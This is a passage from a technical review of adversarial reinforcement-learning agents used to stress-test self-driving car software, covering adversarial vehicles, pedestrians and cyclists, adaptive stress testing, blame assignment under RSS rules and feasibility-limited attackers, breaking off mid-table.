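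Each training run tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, which differed between runs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this deliberately in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*. In their test, the ego has 300 m and 30 seconds to move into the left lane among three other cars, which can only speed up or slow down. They train many adversaries from random starting networks, without exploration, so that each quickly settles on the first weakness it finds. An algorithm then groups the adversaries by the traffic situations they produce, without a preset number of groups. This gives the tester a list of distinct weaknesses instead of thousands of examples of the same crash. The adversaries raised the collision rates of both a rule-based and a learned ego.

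The adversary can fail completely against better followers. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, a 2021 follow-up, three adversaries trained against each of several new followers. Some followers had learned with safety cages, which are rule-based limits on what the network may do, and others had learned without them. Both deep networks kept a safe distance throughout, which is good evidence that they don't share the imitation network's fault, though a stronger adversary might still expose a different one.

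### Highway tests with looser rules

In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) report collision rates above 90% against both a rule-based and a learned ego. They test on a two-lane highway in a simple simulator, with one adversary that starts in any of eight positions around the ego: three ahead, three behind and one on each side. The rule-based ego uses standard car-following and lane-changing models. The learned ego and the adversary are both deep Q-networks.

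The adversary earns a reward for a collision, plus smaller rewards based on the time to collision, which is the distance between the cars divided by their closing speed. One of these smaller rewards is for movement along the road and the other is for movement across it. The adversary receives a penalty for moving away from the ego vehicle.

This reward doesn't depend on who caused the crash, so an adversary that starts behind the ego can ram it and receive the full reward. Kuutti and colleagues had made the same criticism of an earlier study, whose adversary came up from behind at high speed and left the ego almost no way to avoid a crash. The 90% therefore can't be compared with rates from tests in which the ego has to drive into the adversary.

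Kulkarni and colleagues also alternately retrain the learned ego against the adversary and the adversary against the improved ego. An agent that trains only against its latest opponent can lose the ability to handle older ones, so Kulkarni and colleagues also try drawing opponents from a pool of all past versions, either with equal probability or according to chess-style Elo ratings. This retraining lowered the ego's collision rate by 26%. If the rate started at about 90%, the ego still crashed in roughly two-thirds of episodes.

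*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2025) uses a reward that accounts for the adversary's own safety. The adversary gets 1 if only the ego collides, 0.5 if both do and −1 if only the adversary does. It therefore scores highest when it makes the ego crash without crashing itself, for example by making the ego hit a third car. The ego first learns to drive on a four-lane highway among rule-based cars, and its policy then stays fixed while the adversary trains.

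The paper's stated contributions include a test with a "cooperative multi-agent policy", but the method it describes has only one learned ego vehicle, and the conclusion lists training several adversaries together as future work. The paper therefore offers little evidence about cooperative driving.

Its results are also hard to interpret because they show a fall in the ego's reward but include no collision rates. The ego earns 0.5 per step for accelerating or driving at top speed and 0.3 for staying in the right-hand lane, and it loses 1 for a collision. A crash also ends the episode, so the ego misses all later reward. But two steps of slowing down lose the ego as much reward as the collision penalty, so an ego that drives slowly for long enough could lose as much as one that crashes late in the episode. The fall could therefore mean more collisions, more cautious driving or both. An ego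 retrained among the adversaries earned more and lasted longer on average over 100 runs, so at least some of the original ego's episodes probably ended in crashes.

More recent work tests planners closer to the state of the art. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), learned adversaries cause collisions or dangerously short times to collision for Plan-R1, a learned motion planner. In one example, two cars together block the ego vehicle, which could get through when they drove normally. The attacks mainly reduce the ego vehicle's progress and time to collision, and barely change the measures of rule compliance. A version of the planner trained against such adversaries reacts earlier and avoids the failure in several of the same scenes.

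## Pedestrians and cyclists as adversarial agents

Most of the evidence on adversarial pedestrians comes from adaptive stress testing (AST) at simulated crosswalks, and there is hardly any on adversarial cyclists. Qin and colleagues report no experiment with either.

Pedestrians are harder to constrain than cars. A car can't move sideways, and traffic law limits its speed and position, so a few rules exclude most absurd driving by adversarial cars. Real pedestrians sometimes stop dead, turn round or start running near traffic, so forbidding these movements would hide real dangers. But a simulated pedestrian with no restrictions can just walk into the side of the car being tested. Adaptive stress testing (AST) handles this by giving every movement a probability. The pedestrian can still do something odd, but unlikely movements reduce its reward.

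### How adaptive stress testing works

The tester first writes a probability model for everything in the simulation that varies by chance, such as changes in pedestrians' speed or errors in the ego vehicle's sensor readings. During the search, the agent chooses the values of these quantities at every time step. Nothing else in the simulation is random, so repeating the same choices produces the same run.

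The agent looks for the failure that is most likely under the model:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(a_t \mid x_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure at time } T$$

Here x is the state, a is the agent's choice, and p is the probability density of that choice under the model.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* justifies favouring likely failures with the example of an oncoming car, which can always swerve into the ego's lane too late for the ego to avoid a crash. A failure that needs only ordinary behaviour from other road users reveals more about the ego.

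The reward turns this aim into numbers:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(a \mid x) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

R_E is a bonus for reaching a failure, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the sum of the logarithms is largest when the product of the probabilities is largest. The discount factor has to be 1, or the agent could get a smaller penalty for unlikely choices by making them late.

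The bonus has to be large enough that a collision scores higher than a near miss. Suppose a pedestrian who walks normally incurs no likelihood penalty and misses the ego by half a metre, for a score of −0.5, while the movements needed for a collision lower the log-likelihood by 1.5. Without a bonus, the collision scores −1.5, so the agent learns to miss. A bonus of 100 raises the collision's score to 98.5.

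Using log-likelihood as a reward can also encourage the agent to delay the failure, because a probability density can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive. If a pedestrian's sideways acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the density at its average value is about 4, and the agent receives a reward of about 1.4 for each step at that value. The driving studies avoid this by replacing the log-likelihood with a penalty that is zero for average behaviour.

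### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, the ego approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph (11.17 m/s) on an otherwise empty two-lane road. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. Koren and colleagues modified the formula to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead, so the ego slows and stops at the crosswalk but ignores anyone still on the sidewalk.

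The agent chooses six numbers per pedestrian at each step. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration across and along the road, and four set the errors in the self-driving car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The agent can therefore cause a collision through the pedestrian's movement, measurement errors or both.

In the model, a pedestrian on average keeps the same speed and direction. The reward measures departures from this with the Mahalanobis distance M, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the published settings are variances, as the paper describes them, one standard deviation is about 0.32 m/s² across the road and 0.1 m/s² along it. The reward therefore penalises turning towards the ego more than speeding up.

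A collision earns zero, and a run without one earns −10,000 and a further −1,000 for every metre between the ego and the pedestrian. Each earlier step costs log(1 + M). That formula has a side effect, which shows up when a pedestrian gains the same speed gradually or all at once:

| Acceleration in three steps (m/s²) | M at each step | Log-likelihood relative to holding course | Reward with −log(1 + M) | Reward with −M |
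|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 1, 1, 1 | −1.5 | −2.08 | −3 |
| 0.95, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | −4.5 | −1.39 | −3 |

Under the pedestrian model, the gradual change is about 20 times as likely as the sudden one, but the 2018 reward function gives the sudden change a higher reward. An agent that maximises this reward therefore won't always find the most likely failure. The later studies use −M, which gives both changes the same reward. A penalty of M²/2 would match the model. The deep-learning agent also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the penalty for an unlikely movement at step 100 to 37% of what it would be at the start.

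Koren and colleagues compared two search methods, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search records the choices it has tried in a tree and returns more often to promising branches. In this version, it chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and each seed fixes all the movements and sensor errors for one step. Deep reinforcement learning trains a network that uses the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the self-driving car to set each movement and sensor error separately.

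| Pedestrians' distance from the middle of the ego's lane | Simulated steps, tree search | Simulated steps, deep RL | Reward, tree search | Reward, tree search with sensor noise removed | Reward, deep RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2 m | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One at 4 m | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two, at 2 m and 5 m on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

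The network found a failure with a better score in every case. Part of its advantage comes from the sensor noise, because a random seed rarely sets all the errors to zero and log(1 + M) penalizes small errors heavily. For M = 0.1, the penalty is about 19 times what the pedestrian model implies. Without the noise, the scores for the single pedestrian at 2 m are close.

The difference in speed between deep reinforcement learning and tree search is smaller than it looks. Koren and colleagues state that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps, but the figure in their table for the pedestrian at 4 m is 43%. They also multiplied the average for tree search by 100, reasoning that a tester would need many runs to trust the result. A single run of tree search took about 4.9 million steps for the pedestrian at 2 m, six times as many as the network. For the pedestrian at 4 m, it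 found a collision in about 18,500 steps, while the network used 800,000. The count for tree search also stops at a collision, whereas the count for the network covers the whole training.

The most useful failure also required the least from the pedestrian, who starts 4 m away and does little except keep walking. Koren and colleagues blame the ego vehicle because it doesn't monitor pedestrians beyond the kerb. For example, in a lane 3.6 m wide, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s reaches the path of a 1.8 m wide car 0.64 seconds after stepping off the kerb. The ego vehicle covers 7.2 m in that time but needs 8.9 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Tracking the pedestrian's approach to the kerb would have given it another 1.6 seconds.

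In the other two cases, the pedestrian turns towards the self-driving car and causes the collision. Koren and colleagues concede that such failures give designers no guidance, and suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

### One network for many starting conditions

Each of these searches begins from one fixed arrangement of car and pedestrian. A tester who wants to try only three values for each of five starting quantities would have to train 243 agents. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) instead trained one network for the whole range. Each training run starts with random positions and speeds for the pedestrian and the car. The car starts 26 to 44 m from the crosswalk at 8.3 to 14 m/s.

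The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives the starting conditions and its own previous choice. It doesn't need to observe the simulation because, given the starting conditions, its choices fully determine the run. This makes the method easier to connect to commercial simulators that don't expose their internal state.

To compare the new method with earlier ones, Koren and Kochenderfer halved the range of each of the five quantities, which gave 32 regions. They ran the earlier methods separately from the midpoint of each region.

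| Method | Regions with a collision, out of 32 | Average reward of the collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one search per region | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Ordinary network, one per region | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per region | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| One recurrent network for all, tested at the midpoints | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| The same network, best result from starts sampled within each region | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

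Starting from the same 32 midpoints, the shared network caused fewer collisions than the separate networks, but its collisions were more likely on average. That average may be inflated because it leaves out the seven midpoints where the network failed to cause a collision, which probably include some of the hardest. The perfect score in the last row comes from trying various starts in each region and keeping the best, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

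Even so, the shared network needed much less training. It settled on a solution after about 100 rounds, while the separate networks were still improving after 500. A search limited to the midpoints would also have missed the most likely collision, which started elsewhere.

This network generalises across starting conditions but not across changes to the ego. It receives no information about what the ego does during the run, so if new software made the ego brake earlier, the network would still produce movements suited to the old version. In that respect it is more like the fixed list of moves in the pursuit game than the policy that Qin and colleagues want.

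The published reward also has a sign error like the one in Qin and colleagues' final version. Koren and Kochenderfer subtract two penalties already defined as negative, so a pedestrian who misses the ego vehicle by 2 m would earn 120,000, while a collision would earn at most zero. The results show that their program used the right signs.

### Blaming the car

A search for likely failures may find ones that no driver could prevent, and once it has found a failure, it tends to find the same one again. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward to address each problem and tested the two changes in separate experiments.

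To assign blame, they used responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proposed in 2017. No collisions would occur if everyone followed them. RSS first defines a safe distance along the road. For a car travelling at v₁ behind something moving at v₂ in the same direction, it is

$$d = \left[ v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

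where ρ is the response time, a_acc is the hardest acceleration the rules allow, b_min is the braking they require of the car behind, and b_max is the hardest braking possible in front. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula assumes the worst on both sides, with the rear car speeding up until it responds and then braking only as hard as it must.

Corso and colleagues set both braking rates to 0.7 times gravity. They set the response time to zero because their simulated ego reacts without delay. The safe distance is then 9.1 m for an ego driving at 11.17 m/s towards a pedestrian who isn't moving along the road. With a response time of half a second, it would be 15.6 m. A similar formula gives a sideways safe distance of 2 m for a pedestrian walking towards the ego's path at 1.4 m/s.

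The situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. What the ego must do depends on which of them became too short last:

- If it was the distance along the road, the ego must brake at the required rate after the response time.
- If it was the sideways distance, the ego must bring its own sideways speed to zero.

The program labels each step of the ego's trajectory as proper or improper under these rules. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a chosen threshold. In a run of 40 steps with 10 improper ones, for instance, the share is 25%. Runs that don't qualify lose a fixed amount and a further amount that should shrink as the ego behaves worse. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and increases the loss.)

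In a test with one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues trained one agent with each reward and drew 1,000 action sequences from each agent. With the original reward, the ego was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the ego as it drove past. With the RSS reward, every recorded collision involved some improper behaviour, and in most of them the ego had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

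In the example Corso and colleagues use to illustrate the RSS reward, the ego didn't stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, which they attribute to sensor noise. The adversarial agent had added that noise, which could shift the pedestrian's measured position by up to a metre at any step. Blame under the RSS rules is based on the pedestrian's true position, even though the ego's controller received a false one. Whether this is a fault in the ego therefore depends on whether its real sensors could be that wrong.

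The rules can also be too lenient. Suppose a pedestrian comes within the 2 m sideways distance when the ego is only 8 m away. Because the distance along the road was already too short, the rules require the ego to avoid drifting sideways but not to brake. It can hit the pedestrian at 11.2 m/s without blame, although full braking would have cut the speed to about 3.9 m/s. A tester who cares about injuries would need another rule requiring the ego to brake whenever a person is in its path.

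### Rewarding variety

For the problem of repeated failures, Corso and colleagues added a second car and a second pedestrian. The pedestrians start 3 m from the middle of the lane, on opposite sides, and walk towards it at 0.5 m/s. The lead car starts 20 m from the crosswalk, travelling at 11.1 m/s, and the other car follows 17 m behind at 12.5 m/s. A failure occurs when the lead car is less than half a metre from a pedestrian or the other car.

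(The condition for pedestrians reads "longitudinal or lateral", which would make it a failure for someone to cross in front of a car that has stopped well short of them. Both distances presumably have to be below half a metre.)

The new reward is larger for failures whose trajectories differ more from those already found. To compare two trajectories, the program divides each into the same number of segments, takes the average position in each segment and averages the distances between matching positions. If three pairs of positions are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 m apart, the dissimilarity is 0.6 m.

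Tree search returned the maximum of 25 failures with both rewards:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| The two cars get too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 reports produced with the original reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then approached it. An engineer would learn nothing about the ego's driving from these reports. The other reward produced four cases in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely.

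Even so, pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures. Failures with different trajectories can have the same cause, since a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car from many directions. The reward also makes the agent give up some likelihood for variety, and Corso and colleagues don't report how likely the new failures were. They proposed combining the two rewards in future work, which would restrict the variety to cases where the car was at fault.

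### A pedestrian trained to be hit

*Suicidal Pedestrian* (Yang, Kujanpää et al., 2023) drops the probability model and trains a pedestrian in the CARLA simulator to collide with the car under test. It uses two rewards, one for any collision and one for collisions at high speed. The pedestrian can start almost anywhere and move freely, although the thesis version limits its initial distance from the car.

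The two driving algorithms under test had learned to drive from sensor data by imitating examples. This test is more demanding than those in the crosswalk studies, where a short formula controlled the car using the pedestrian's position, supplied as a few numbers. Yang and colleagues report that the pedestrian was effective at exposing the algorithms' wrong decisions.

The number of those collisions does not show how many a good driver could have avoided. A pedestrian agent rewarded for any collision can earn its reward by running into a stationary car, which was the useless failure in Corso and colleagues' test. The high-speed reward may help if it depends on the car's speed, because hitting a stopped car would then earn little. If it depends on the pedestrian's speed, the agent could just learn to run into a stopped car at higher speed.

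The agent can instead choose only how the crossing begins. In *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020), a reinforcement-learning controller picks five values that define a pedestrian crossing, and the simulator then runs it. The controller's reward combines an RSS violation, the distance and a collision. The method samples the pedestrian's speeds and accelerations from distributions based on earlier research and limits how quickly they can change. This makes the movement more believable, but the controller chooses only once per run and can't respond to the ego vehicle.

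### Pedestrians modelled on people

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) object that adversaries such as the suicidal pedestrian may lead developers to build overcautious cars. They used COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive traffic, decide to cross, and move. Its settings differ between simulated people, and chance makes the same person behave differently from run to run. They searched for simulated people and timings that produced a dangerous encounter, rather than training the pedestrian to attack.

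The first experiment compared COMMOTIONS with CARLA's standard walker at a zebra crossing. The ego vehicle approached at 30 km/h, controlled either by CARLA's driving program or by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The pedestrian appeared when the ego vehicle was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds from the crossing, and each combination ran 20 times.

The human-like pedestrian was never hit, while the standard walker had several collisions with both driving programs, mostly at gaps of 10 and 14 seconds. The standard walker follows a path and makes only simple attempts to avoid nearby objects, without predicting where the car will be. The human-like pedestrians crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and nearly 100% at 18 seconds, much as real pedestrians are more willing to cross when the gap is longer. So even a walker with no adversarial training can produce collisions that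 reflect its own crude behaviour more than the car's.

Wang and colleagues then created 100 simulated people and ran up to 60 trials for each to find the most dangerous timing against CARLA's driving program. They measured danger by post-encroachment time, the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. For eight of the 100 people, it fell below 1.5 seconds, which they treated as unsafe.

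Finally, they adjusted one setting of the driving program, the distance at which it starts an emergency stop. They tuned it on the dangerous encounters, on an equal number of random encounters with human-like pedestrians, and on encounters with a rule-based "jaywalker" that can dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. They tested every version on the same 100 human-like pedestrians, each at the most dangerous timing from the search:

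| Setting tuned on | Average time between road users | Shortest time | Runs with sudden braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Dangerous human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the car on the jaywalker made it brake sharply more often than tuning it on human-like pedestrians, but added only about a fifth of a second of delay per encounter. The car stayed above the 1.5-second threshold with all 100 people, none of whom had been part of the tuning. The exaggerated adversary therefore led to a setting that was safe for pedestrians who behaved more normally, though the ride was somewhat less comfortable.

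The comparison also favours the setting tuned on dangerous encounters, because the 100 test cases include the eight used to tune it. Testing on a new sample of simulated people would be fairer. The experiment covers only one setting, one crossing and one driving program that doesn't actively yield to pedestrians, so it is too narrow to establish how much realism a test needs.

Reinforcement learning can also produce human-like pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) gives a pedestrian in CARLA 40 points for reaching the other side and deducts 120 if a vehicle hits it. The pedestrian also loses 3 points for coming within 3 m of a vehicle without being hit, and can gain up to 5 for progress. Under the two largest weights alone, a pedestrian who would otherwise never get across gains on average from any crossing with less than a 25% chance of being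 hit. Most people would be much more cautious, although a pedestrian who can wait for a better gap has less reason to take the risk.

A tester could start from such a pedestrian and add a modest reward for making the ego vehicle fail, while still penalizing the pedestrian for collisions. Wachi similarly gave his cars both an adversarial reward and a personal reward for driving well.

### Cyclists

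Cyclists move faster than pedestrians and can't turn as sharply. Three seconds before reaching the self-driving car's path, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is 4.2 m away, while a cyclist riding at 5 m/s is 15 m away and may be hidden behind parked cars. A pedestrian can turn on the spot, but a cyclist has to lean, and at 5 m/s with a lean of 20 degrees the tightest turn has a radius of about 7 m. A cyclist agent that could choose any acceleration in any direction, like the pedestrian in the AST studies, would make movements that are impossible on a bicycle.

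According to the trade publication Automotive Testing Technology International, cyclists may ride between lanes, treat stop signs as yield signs, move sideways quickly, or get off and walk their bicycles. Bicycles also differ in speed, length and outline, and include recumbents, electric bikes and bicycles with trailers.

The ado rules would therefore have to depend on where the cyclist is. For example, G(path ⇒ v ≤ 4) limits the speed to 4 m/s on a shared path, and a separate rule would cover the road. The rules can't completely forbid moving from the path to the road, because real cyclists do it and it is worth testing. Stop-sign rules would have to follow local law, since some places let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs.

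There appears to be no published test in which a cyclist learns by reinforcement learning to react to the ego during a run. The closest work, *Learning to Collide* (2020), trains a program to choose the cyclist's starting position and related settings. It uses a policy-gradient method, which makes well-rewarded choices more likely, with a reward that falls as the distance from the ego grows. *SafeBench* (2022), a platform for comparing safety tests, describes the method as optimising only the cyclist's initial pose. The original work covered an obstacle that appears while the car is turning, and *SafeBench* extends the method to eight types of scenario.

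*Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020) also places a cyclist at a junction, riding at constant speed. It searches for many different dangerous starting conditions instead of one, and uses a simple reinforcement-learning method as a baseline. These tests can show that an ego fails to notice or yield to a cyclist on a collision course, but not what happens if the cyclist brakes, swerves or hesitates in response to the ego.

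In *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, a manuscript completed in 2020, Noronha and Oh (2026) instead train the car to deal safely with a cyclist. Their method calculates how safe each state is, allowing for the cyclist's response to the car. A tester could use a similar calculation to choose starting states for an adversarial cyclist, but nobody seems to have tried it.

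*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times with a real self-driving vehicle. In the first scenario, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 of the 15 runs. The second scenario used a scooter, which is the nearest physical evidence for cyclists. In 9 of its 15 runs, the vehicle turned left without changing its path for the accelerating scooter.

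The result shows that failures of this kind can occur outside a simulator, even with safety measures that made the scenarios easier, such as a lower vehicle speed. The researchers call it definitive evidence that their scenarios expose real risks, but 9 failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 84%, and all the runs used a single vehicle. A scooter rider can also accelerate without pedalling, so the result is weak evidence of how the same vehicle would handle a bicycle.

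## Checking that a failure is realistic, avoidable and the car's fault

When a lead car brakes sharply and a tailgating ego hits it, an engineer has something to repair. When a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing ego, there is probably nothing to repair, although the test counts a collision in both cases. To tell such failures apart, a tester has to answer four questions:

1. Could the ado agent physically have moved that way?
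2. Would a real road user plausibly do it?
3. Could the ego have avoided the failure?
4. Who was at fault?

The answers don't always go together:

| Failure | Possible | Plausible | Avoidable | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car slides sideways into the ego's lane without turning | No | No | Perhaps | Nobody, since it can't happen |
| A lead car speeds up and slows down until the ego is accelerating hard, then brakes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Ego |
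| A slow car pulls out 28 m ahead of an ego driving at 108 km/h | Yes | Yes | No | Other car |
| A car runs a red light in full view, and the ego has time to brake but drives on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |

In the last row, the other driver creates the danger, but the ego's software still needs fixing. Under the RSS rules that Corso and colleagues used to assign blame, a car must avoid a collision whenever it can do so without causing another.

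### A cut-in that keeps the rules and can't be avoided

The third row works out as follows. The ego is driving at 30 m/s past a queue that is moving at 10 m/s in the next lane. A car in the queue starts to pull out when its rear bumper is 28 m ahead of the ego's front bumper. It holds its speed and moves across with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², which is gentle on dry asphalt. It never speeds or reverses, and it is still about 3 m in front when it enters the ego's path, so it keeps all the usual ado rules. (A traffic court might disagree, since most countries forbid pulling out unless it is safe.)

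The ego is 28 m from the other car and closing at 20 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to match the other car's speed. If its sensors and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it needs another 6 m, for a total of 31 m, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 7 m/s. A barrier beside its lane leaves too little room to swerve.

The answer changes if the analysis starts earlier. An ego car that had slowed to 20 m/s beside the queue would have needed only about 9 m. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on whether a competent driver would have slowed down before anyone pulled out. Every collision is unavoidable in its last moments, so *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the final 0.8 seconds before a collision when it counts the moments at which the car could not physically have avoided crashing.

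### Enforcing the limits

The easiest limit to enforce is a bound on each action. Kuutti and colleagues limited their adversarial lead car's acceleration to values a real car could reach. But bounds on single actions don't rule out unrealistic sequences, and the lead car could still switch between full braking and full acceleration 25 times a second.

Penalties during training can cover whole sequences of actions. They lower the agent's reward for breaking rules but leave the forbidden actions available, so the agent may still choose one in a new run, especially from a state it rarely met in training. Showing that this is rare takes many test runs. If an agent breaks no rules in 100 independent runs, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as 3% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

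A filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. This works well for rules about the next moment, such as a speed limit, but other rules require the filter to look further ahead. A car approaching a red light at 15 m/s needs almost 19 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so a filter that only checks whether the next action takes the car over the stop line will intervene too late. The tester also has to keep the filter when reusing the agent, because an agent trained with a filter never had to learn the rule.

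Checking the finished trace gives a firm answer for that run, whatever happened in training. However, it only catches violations of written rules at moments the simulator recorded. It also happens too late to rescue an invalid run, so an agent that often breaks the rules wastes simulation time.

The SMT-solver check that Qin and colleagues planned would be stronger, because it examines the trained policy itself. Nobody appears to have published such a check for a driving adversary of this kind. Network size isn't the obstacle, since Katz and colleagues used a solver in 2017 on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units, and the small lead-car network described earlier has 128.

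To check a rule, a solver needs equations for everything that affects it. The rule "Never accelerate when already at the speed limit" depends only on the lead car's speed and chosen action, so a solver could probably check it. But whether a merging car stays in front of the ego car also depends on the ego car's software and on CARLA's vehicle physics, which nobody has written as a compact set of equations.

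### FREA and the largest feasible region

All these methods constrain the ado agent, so none of them would reject the 28 m cut-in. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, added a limit based on what the ego can still do. They first define a violation function h, which is −1 when the ego is farther than a set distance from every other vehicle and a positive number M when it isn't. The value of a state is then

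$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

This takes the worst moment of the run under each policy π the ego could follow, then picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If the value at a state is zero or less, at least one policy keeps the ego clear from there. The largest feasible region is the set of all such states, and outside it no policy can keep the ego clear.

Chen and colleagues estimate this region in advance, because running the ego under test shows only what one controller does and so can't reveal it. They use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without driving. The data are safe and unsafe recordings of several driving programs.

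The attacking car then learns by PPO, with two objectives. If the ego is inside the region now and at the next step, the update favours the attack. Otherwise, it favours moves that bring the ego back towards the region. Like a penalty, this shapes what the attacking car learns but doesn't block any move in a later run.

The tests took place at junctions in two CARLA towns, with a driving program called Expert as the ego. The infeasible ratio measures how often the ego was outside the estimated region:

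| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a feasibility limit | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

In Town05, FREA cut collisions by almost nine-tenths but barely changed the infeasible ratio. The ego collided in only 5% of cases, which is odd if collisions were so often unavoidable. One reason may be that h also counts near misses as violations. The two percentages may also count different things, or the estimated feasible region may be too small.

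The attacks still distinguish good drivers from worse ones. With FREA's attackers in Town05, Expert collided in 4% of cases and PlanT, a learned planner, in 10%, compared with 0% and 1% in ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues didn't report replaying those collisions with a better driver, so they haven't shown that the collisions were avoidable. They also acknowledge that the region changes with the training settings and that the attackers tend to break traffic rules, so it is unclear whether the car was at fault.

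### SaFeR, which picks from likely moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the feasibility limit while the attacking car is driving. The car chooses from 3,969 moves twice a second. Each move combines an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² with a turning rate of up to 1.5 radians per second. These bounds alone allow impossible moves. At 20 m/s, turning at the maximum rate would need a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times what tyres can normally provide.

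A network trained on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset therefore ranks the moves by how likely a human driver would be to make them, and SaFeR keeps the top 20. It then picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the ego while leaving the ego inside the feasible region. If all 20 would push the ego out, it picks the one with the lowest V. Because of this fallback, SaFeR can't fully guarantee that the ego has an escape.

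Restricting the adversary to likely moves doesn't guarantee that the whole manoeuvre is likely. If each move is one-fifth as likely as the most likely option, a five-second manoeuvre of ten moves is almost ten million times less likely than one that takes the most likely option every time.

Cui and colleagues estimate the feasible region with the same equations as FREA, and their published settings make it possible to see how the estimate can go wrong. The target for each recorded action is

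$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V(s')\}$$

with γ = 0.99 and M = 16. An action that leads to safety gets −1, and one that leads to a certain violation gets about 15.8. The program then fits V to these targets, giving the lower ones four times the weight so that V moves towards the best action.

Suppose braking always saves the ego from some state, but only half of the recorded drivers braked. The fitted value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 15.8, or about 2.4, which is above zero, so the program would label the state hopeless. About 80% of the recorded actions would have to be safe before the label changed. With M = 4, half would be enough. A real network also learns from neighbouring states, so the numbers won't be exact, but the boundary depends on an arbitrary constant and on how well the recorded drivers drove. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found their estimate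 unstable, which they attribute mainly to too little data.

SaFeR may also classify an inescapable state as escapable, because two-thirds of its 300,000 training interactions come from ordinary simulated traffic. The ego may be able to escape from a state in that traffic but not when the other car keeps attacking.

The main test used 1,000 Waymo scenarios in two stages. In the first, the ego replayed its recorded path and couldn't react. In the second, a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner drove the ego:

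| Attacker | Collides with the replayed ego | DiffusionPlanner copes |
|---|---|---|
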